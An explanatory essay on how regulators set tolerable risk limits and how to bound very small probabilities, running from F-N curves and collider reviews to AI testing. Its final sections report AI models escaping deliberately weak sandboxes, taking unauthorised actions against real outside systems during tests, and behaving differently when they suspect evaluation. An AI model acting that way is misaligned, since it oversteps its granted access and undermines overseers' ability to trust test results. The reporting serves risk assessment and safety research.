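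| Unacceptable risk for workers, UK | 1 in 1,000 a year | One worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable risk for the public, UK | 1 in 10,000 a year | One person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk, UK | 1 in a million a year | One person | 1 in a million |
| Launch casualty, individual | 1 in a million per launch | Most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Launch casualties, collective | 1 in 10,000 expected per launch | The whole public | 1 in 100 expected |
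| Safety equipment at SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ per hour | One safety function | 1 in 12 |
| Safety equipment at SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ per hour | One safety function | 1 in 11,000 |

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. Added up over all of an airliner's catastrophic conditions for a year, it is about three times looser than the limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, even though the original figure is 100,000 times smaller. For a passenger who flies 50 hours a year, the same aviation total comes to about 1 in 200,000 a year, which would fall in Britain's tolerable band.

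Most of these limits also depend little on how many people one accident would kill. The FAA's most severe class, catastrophic, starts at two deaths, so a failure that would kill ten people on a small jet has the same limit as one that would kill 500 on a large one. The British limits on individual risk are the same whether a plant has five neighbours or 50,000, although HSE has a separate limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more.

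## Limits for risks that could kill everyone

HSE has a separate limit for large industrial accidents. It judges a site's risk intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. This limit is a single point on a graph called an F-N curve, which plots *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, against *N*. Regulators draw a line through such a point to set limits for accidents of other sizes.

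TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the usual formula for the line:

*F* ≤ *C*/*N*ᵅ

*C* sets the height of the line and α sets how steeply it falls. If α is 1, the line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, and an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If α is 2, such an accident must be a hundred times as rare.

Suppose a chemical plant could have a fire that kills ten people once in 2,000 years and an explosion that kills 100 once in 15,000 years. A line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point allows accidents that kill at least 100 people once in 10,000 years, so the plant passes. With a slope of −2, the line allows them only once in 20,000 years, and the plant fails.

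### Why some limits fall faster than deaths rise

The Dutch limit for industrial sites has a slope of −2. It allows an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more once in 10 million years. At 50 deaths, it is 500 times stricter than the British limit. TU Delft attributes the steep slope to the public's aversion to large accidents.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences expressed this aversion as a limit on the expected number of deaths a year plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how far the toll typically strays from its average. A hazard with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person and a hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. For a rare disaster that kills *N* people, the standard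 deviation is roughly *N* times the square root of the probability, so keeping it constant means cutting the probability by a factor of 100 whenever *N* rises tenfold, which is a slope of −2.

Regulators disagree about whether large accidents deserve this extra weight. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1 and told inspectors to go by expected deaths, because recent research had questioned a mathematical penalty for size. Dutch policy is inconsistent. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch safety policy, the cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences count every death equally. Hong Kong's guidelines have a cut-off at 1,000 deaths, which a report published by the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department (2024) describes as a vertical line running down to a frequency of one in a billion a year.

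### From 50 deaths to eight billion

Applying the British limit to all of humanity takes it far beyond its intended range. HSE based it on the risk from a group of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and eight billion deaths is 160 million times as many as 50. Still, the calculation shows that the choice of slope, which matters little for a factory, greatly changes the limit for a risk to everyone.

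With a slope of −1, the permitted interval grows from 5,000 years to 5,000 × 160 million, or 800 billion years. With a slope of −2, it grows to 5,000 × (160 million)², or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ years.

Under HSE's limits for individuals, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is at the edge of what HSE calls broadly acceptable, although it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. This is because the limits apply to each person's risk, and each person's risk from extinction equals the probability of extinction.

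| Rule applied to an event that kills all 8 billion people | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths a year at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British 50-death limit, slope of −1 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| British 50-death limit, slope of −2 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
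| Dutch industrial limit, slope of −2 | 1 in 6.4 × 10²² | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |

The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, averaged over the years to 2100, was about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within HSE's tolerable band for individual risk, but about 40 million times higher than the limit set by the line with a slope of −1.

The individual limits count extinction as eight billion separate deaths. They give no weight to the people who would never be born, or to the loss of anyone who could recover. A line with a slope of −1 accounts for the total number of deaths, but only among people alive now, and it gives the last death the same weight as the first.

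For an event that would kill everyone, a slope of −2 sets the limit that a slope of −1 would set for an event that killed 1.3 × 10¹⁸ people. The extra weight comes from the public's dislike of big accidents at chemical plants, not from concern for future generations, so any rough match with the number of people who might live in future is a coincidence.

Even on the steeper line, the limits for killing 99% of humanity and for killing everyone differ by only about 2%. But the last 1% matters enormously to anyone who cares about future generations, because survivors could have children and rebuild. Such a person needs a separate limit for extinction, which a steeper slope won't provide. An F-N curve also can't represent a catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses control to AI but nobody dies, because *N* would be zero.

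### Igniting the atmosphere

A few people have had to decide without any such rule whether to risk a worldwide disaster. Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction that would burn up the atmosphere or the oceans. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis in 1946.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's case that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere convincing. They argued from well-established physics that fusing nitrogen nuclei wouldn't sustain a reaction, and that reactions in steam from the oceans were even less dangerous. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted more work on the subject. But they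 gave no estimate of the risk and no basis for calculating one.

The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine interview, in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than that. Compton reportedly said the calculated figure came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe had been central to the original calculations. When Kent asked him about this in 2000, he replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe thought it "far, far too large", and said no meaningful probability could be drawn from the analysis because the conditions for ignition couldn't plausibly be reached.

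Later accounts of the number differ by as much as a factor of 90. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on controlling AI, calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as three in 100,000. A Guardian article, archived by News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives one in three million.

Kent suspects that Compton did say roughly what Buck reported, since Compton apparently never corrected it. If so, Compton thought a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth was about the most that the bomb could justify during a world war. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. The project was secret, so nobody could ask the public beforehand. Readers in 1959 don't seem to have minded, since Kent found no sign of a controversy.

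### The particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. When *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the collider might create a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, recounts that he then mentioned, apparently as an afterthought, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter made partly of strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story.

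The laboratory asked four physicists to review the danger. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Wilczek was one of them. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered black holes, strangelets and a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" all three and that there was no reason to delay.

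The reviewers also wanted evidence that didn't rest only on theory about strangelets, so they looked at the Moon. Cosmic rays have been striking it for 4.5 billion years, sometimes in collisions like those at RHIC, without destroying it. The more such collisions it has survived, the lower the risk from each one must be. But the comparison requires assumptions about how fast strangelets would move and whether they would survive hitting the Moon. Depending on those assumptions, the revised report's upper limits on the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000.

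Kent points out that these limits are less certain than they look. The reviewers set each limit at the risk level where the Moon should have met one dangerous strangelet so far. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. A limit that held with 95% confidence would have to be about three times as high.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a second group of physicists used the rate at which stars explode to put the chance of a rapid disaster below 1 in 50 million over ten years. They concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt" and said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run carried the maximum risk they had calculated, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time would be 63%.

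Kent mainly objects that both groups called their limits safe without asking what level of risk was acceptable. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Six billion people were then alive, so a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and the revised report's weakest limit, 1 in 100,000, means 60,000. Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if a radiation leak were certain to kill 120 members of the public, and he sees no reason to prefer the same number of expected deaths from the end of the world. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a CERN panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

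Multiplying is legitimate, but the 120 deaths are an upper limit, not an estimate, because the Moon and stars would look the same if the risk were zero, as most physicists believe it is. Kent accepts this and takes no position on whether the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. He objects only to offering the astronomical limits as sufficient reassurance.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the comforting phrases and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that they also conceded that none of the astronomical limits would rule out strangelets with sufficiently unlucky properties. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version of the review, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to have them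 authorised again.

Kent then tried to work out an acceptable level of risk. Britain's radiation protection board wanted the risk from a nuclear waste site kept to about one in a million a year for accidents that would typically kill about five people. If the limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises (a slope of −1), it becomes roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ a year for six billion deaths. That is about 1,000 times stricter than the extended HSE limit, because the waste rule is much stricter to begin with.

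To include future generations, Kent supposes that ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population, and lowers the limit to 1 in 10²² a year. Kent calls this calculation crude. It counts the absence of future people as a loss, a view Kent holds but doesn't expect everybody to accept.

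One objection is that these limits ignore the benefits of research, which might include a tiny chance of a discovery that saves huge numbers of lives. Kent partly agrees, since a benefit can justify a risk. But it can't make the risk negligible, and the public had been told that the risk was negligible.

Several people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is about one in a billion a year. Kent answers that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. Nobody could excuse a factory that killed 10,000 bystanders a year by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

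CERN faced the same worries before it started the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider in 2008. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no basis for any concerns". It argued that theory excluded stable black holes and that, even if the theory was wrong, any dangerous kind would already have destroyed dense stars. By then, data from RHIC had also strengthened the case against strangelets. This was better evidence than the Moon alone had provided, but the review's conclusions again did not include an acceptable probability of disaster.

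In both collider cases, physicists assessed the risk, and the laboratories that wanted to run the machines chose whom to consult. Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in it to take part. A separate problem is that the physicists' arguments could be mistaken.

### A particle from Mars

Space agencies set a limit in advance for bringing rock back from Mars, because there is a remote chance that the rock contains something alive and harmful. The European requirement, quoted in *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026), limits the probability of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle at least 0.01 micrometres across to one in a million over the first 100 years after launch from Mars.

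The one-in-a-million figure dates from a 1999 letter that set the terms for an earlier plan. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) explains that the figure was meant to be a level that governments and the public already accepted elsewhere, and strict enough to show what safety would cost. The European Space Agency had asked the foundation to review the figure, and 12 experts compared it with limits in other fields.

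The experts found a limit of one in a million almost everywhere. They said it was "almost impossible to find a justification for it", but they recommended keeping it. The limit was sometimes per year and sometimes per lifetime, and the harm could be cancer or death. The American guideline for sterilising surgical instruments uses the same figure and describes the choice as "strictly arbitrary". The experts listed one in a million as HSE's boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk, but HSE uses it as the boundary of broadly acceptable risk.

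The one-in-a-million limit applies only to the release of a particle, and the experts stressed that it wasn't an acceptable risk of catastrophe. For a disaster to follow, the particle must also carry an organism that can survive on Earth, reproduce, spread and do serious harm. The experts thought this very unlikely but said nobody could calculate the probability, so they set a limit on the part that engineers can calculate.

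The limit therefore cuts an unknown risk by a factor of a million. The British line with a slope of −1 allows about a 1 in 8 billion chance of extinction over 100 years. To stay within it, a release would need to have less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone, which most biologists would probably find easy to believe. With a slope of −2, the chance would need to be less than about 1 in a trillion, which nobody could show for an unknown organism.

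The experts also considered forbidding the mission unless someone could show that it posed no appreciable risk. They rejected this version of the precautionary principle because nobody could ever show that, and the mission would be cancelled. They chose a version that requires the best available technology, with the one-in-a-million limit as a backstop.

The public had little part in setting the number. In January 2012, the foundation held a workshop on how people perceive risk, which advised the experts on how the public was likely to react. NASA (2022) told the public that the mission would take numerous steps aimed at "preventing any uncontained, unsterilized Mars material from being delivered to Earth". That sounds more absolute than the engineers' requirement. The review that Stoll presented found the limit still adequate but called it "a practical convention". It recommended studies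 of what the public thinks after recent pandemics, and an immediate reassessment if anyone confirms signs of life on Mars before the samples leave.

Containment also lets scientists learn more before they take a bigger risk. Since the National Academies' *Mars Sample Return* (1997), the advice has been to treat samples from Mars as hazardous until tests show otherwise. USGS's *Mars sample return campaign* (2026) proposes a three-step test for deciding when the samples can leave a high-security laboratory.

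### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control, as Compton was said to have calculated the risk of the atomic bomb test. Tegmark and three students at MIT had named this probability the "Compton constant" in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. He said it wasn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it", according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He also wanted several companies to agree on a method, so that their results would put political pressure on all of them.

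Tegmark puts the Compton constant at about 90%, but the paper doesn't derive that figure. It models oversight as a contest between a weaker AI and the stronger one it supervises. Once trusted, the stronger AI supervises one that is stronger still. In the paper's numerical examples, this succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer. Elo is a rating scale from chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about one point in eleven games. According to the paper, its formula would estimate the real Compton constant only after researchers had tested it in more realistic settings.

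Getting from there to 90% requires several further assumptions: that companies will build a superintelligence, that it will be far ahead of its overseers, that success in the paper's games is a fair guide to controlling it, and that people won't have a better method of control. The risk also depends on how often the contest is repeated. If each attempt carries an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance of still being in control after ten attempts is 35%. The paper therefore recommends that developers estimate how often the risk recurs as well as how large it is.

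The physicists at Los Alamos could argue from known reactions that the conditions for a disaster wouldn't arise. AI companies have no comparable theory of when a superintelligence would escape, so any Compton constant they published soon would depend mostly on assumptions like these. Tegmark's proposal also leaves out the more useful part of Buck's story, in which Compton chose the highest risk he would accept before seeing the result. Under the proposal, a company could calculate a 1% chance of losing control, publish it, and still go ahead.

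## When a very small probability can be believed

The physicists who reviewed the colliders gave upper limits on the risk as low as 1 in 50 billion. Such a limit is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and careful people get complicated reasoning wrong far more often than once in 50 billion attempts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this possibility, known as argument error. Whoever writes a safety report estimates the probability of harm on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the probability of harm itself has to add the case in which the argument is wrong:

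P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(harm if it is wrong) × P(wrong)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and thinks that even with a flaw there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

So the report supports a probability of only about one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the second product, and the total would barely change if the report's stated probability were one in a trillion.

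Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers also stay in print. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

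Good basic theory doesn't prevent such mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

One of the collider reviews had a flaw too. Its argument took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the review had assumed, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected limit was one in a trillion a year, lower than the original, so the flaw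 was harmless, but nobody could have known that before it was found.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of harm if the safety argument is wrong. Suppose the public would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues didn't think anyone could assume that without a substantial further argument. A physicist might reply that a mistake in a safety report doesn't create a dangerous particle. That reply is weaker for advanced AI, because a very capable model that a developer wrongly concludes is harmless may still do harm. If the developer's argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe given an error is 10%, the risk is at least 1 in 1,000, whatever figure the developer calculated.

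*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the collider, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument about the physical world is that reliable, so practically all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

A second, independent argument makes a very small risk estimate much easier to believe, even though any argument could be wrong. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the first example drops to about 2 in a billion. If a flaw in one gives the other a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red" team to argue that the danger is real.

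They accept that their own paper could be wrong. Even with a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about 1 in 10 million.

### What a clean test record proves

Testing needs less theory than a long safety argument, but it can rule out only fairly common failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why Kent complained that the limits based on the Moon's survival should have been about three times as high.

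| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed if a trial lasts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure during the last of these tests would raise the requirement to about 540,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the testing, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still need 1,000 years to fly three billion hours.

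Two papers from 1993 examined whether anything could fill this gap for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could. Extrapolating from how quickly testers find and fix bugs also takes far too much testing. Another method is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. This brings the failure rate down to the required level only if the versions fail independently, and no practical experiment can confirm that they do when failures are so rare.

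Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who starts with no view about a program's failure rate and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing can be only about 50% sure that it will run for another 1,000. Evidence of good engineering justifies somewhat more confidence, but not nearly enough to conclude that the program will fail less than once in a billion hours. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they became interested in that level because some safety-critical systems were supposed to meet it.

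Engineers can show by testing that a system meets a less demanding target. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels they can justify scientifically "relatively modest". To show that a shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, they need 30,000 tests without a failure, which take about seven months at ten minutes each. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure software reliability where they can, because they may miss chances to reduce the risk if they merely follow a standard.

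Aviation regulators avoid the problem by requiring strict development methods instead of a software failure rate. According to *Design for Validation*, a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the agency couldn't fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. The paper recommends designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. People in aviation can also learn from accidents, since investigators study each crash and regulators can ground the fleet, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

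### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster of 1986, found that engineers' estimates were nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68, before the fleet retired in 2011. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than 1 in a million.

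The Shuttle also shows how quickly a small doubt about an argument can become important. Suppose that before the first flight an outsider was 99% sure of the managers' figure and gave the engineers' figure a 1% chance of being right. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, which was nearly 800 times more probable if the engineers were right than if the managers were. That one accident should have made the outsider about 89% sure of the engineers' figure.

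The record for reactors is closer to what regulators wanted. The world's commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five large ones have had a core meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 6,700 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Including partial meltdowns in some earlier and smaller reactors would raise the rate.

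At the American limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, two would be expected in 20,000 reactor-years, so three is not very surprising. But if the risk at all those reactors had been 1 in 100,000 per year, a figure found in risk assessments of some individual plants, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 1 in 900. At Fukushima, a tsunami much higher than the planners had allowed for knocked out the power to several reactors at once. A calculation based on a lower wave underestimates the risk, however good the data on pumps and generators.

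### Forecasting rare AI behaviour from small samples

AI developers have a similar problem, because they may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then let the public send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extrapolate from one to the other. It relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. A prompt that the model refuses in every test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. An example with invented numbers shows how the forecast works:

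1. Collect 1,000 prompts and estimate each one's chance of producing the bad behaviour.
2. Look at the ten highest chances. Say the tenth highest, which one prompt in 100 reaches, is 10⁻⁶, and the highest, which one in 1,000 reaches, is 10⁻⁴.
3. Find the trend. Here, going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 shrank the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third.
4. Extend the trend. Another third off gives an exponent of about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a chance of about 1 in 460. For the worst prompt in 100,000, the exponent is about 1.8 and the chance about 1 in 60.

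Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to all ten points. They plot −log(−log *p*), where *p* is a prompt's chance of producing the behaviour, against the logarithm of the share of prompts with a higher *p*. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line for the prompts with the highest *p*.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were far off. About a third were too low. In most of these experiments, the bad behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence, which is much easier to measure than real harm.

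The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Even then, a small sample can miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. They also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring how likely each response was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

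One proposal is to change the model instead of the forecast. Training penalises the model when its worst scores on a large set of prompts differ from a forecast based on a small set, and blocks changes that would make the model riskier. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two simple test settings, and typically by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. A developer would still need to know whether the improvement holds for kinds of prompt that training never covered.

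Testing each prompt only once can greatly understate how many prompts can produce harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. One version of Llama, Meta's open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. With their method, 500 samples are enough to estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt, but harmless changes to the prompt's wording can change that risk by several orders of magnitude.

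### Estimates from inside a model

Sampling is least useful when a model misbehaves only in response to a cue that testers can't guess. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) therefore looked for methods that might work without an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton fed random text to tiny language models and estimated how often a particular word or symbol would come next. To find the true rates, they ran each model 4.3 billion times per type of text, and they chose outputs with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

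One approach searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having oversampled them. Another records the model's internal activity just before each output and splits every record into two parts. Pairing each first part with each second part turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent.

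Searching gave better estimates than the other approach, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still wanted to pursue the other approach, because a search can't succeed if the triggering input is too hard to find.

Later work has improved the methods, but only for small or untrained networks. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. They suggest that an auditor may prefer a method that errs on the high side when the risk is a catastrophe. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents a way to estimate the average output of wide, untrained networks without running any samples, and shows that it is much more efficient than sampling.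 Developers can't yet use such methods to estimate the chance that a large commercial model will do something disastrous.

### Failure rates in recent tests

Some failures are common enough that their rate can be measured by counting them. Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a study at Anthropic, gave models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes and left something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave much less often. Simple measures, such as explaining the sandbox's rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%.

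Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's newest top model did better than its predecessors. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Even 3.1% is thousands of times the 1 in 100,000 per flight hour that the FAA allows for a "major" failure. But the comparison is loose, because a test scenario isn't an hour of flight, the testers set out to tempt the models, and nobody was hurt.

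The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and left its internet access on. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%.

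The rate can also depend on which trials are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company found the first three in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It found the fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, so the four cases give a rate of about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the model had little opportunity to break into anything in most of those transcripts.

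Because of these incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

### Why a test isn't a sample of real use

The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI. An attacker who fails with one prompt will try a different one, and will share whatever works. Users also give new models tasks that nobody would have trusted to older ones, so past prompts are a poor guide to future use.

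Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If such a model passed 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.03%. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 400 trials are informative, and the limit rises to 0.75%. If it misbehaved only when it was sure it was not being tested, even those 400 might be uninformative.

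A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. In an audit, Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Suspicion could make a model look worse as well as better. In the four break-ins, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, so it may have taken risks it would have avoided if it had believed the targets were real.

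Testers can miss failures too. AISI uses an automated monitor to count how often models try to cheat in tests, and treats its counts as lower limits because the monitor may miss some attempts.

### Risk models and expert estimates

Developers can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so they have to rely on a model of how it might happen or on expert judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how to adapt the methods of nuclear and aviation engineers to AI. As in a reactor's risk assessment, the analyst writes out the steps that lead to the harm. For AI, the probability of each step has to come from test results, past incidents or structured interviews with experts.

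Suppose criminals try to use an AI model to attack electricity grids 50 times a year. One attempt in ten gets useful help despite the safeguards, one in 100 of those leads to a working attack, and one working attack in 20 causes a major blackout. The expected number of major blackouts is 50 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0025 a year, or one every 400 years. If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from about one every 5 years to one every 32,000 years.

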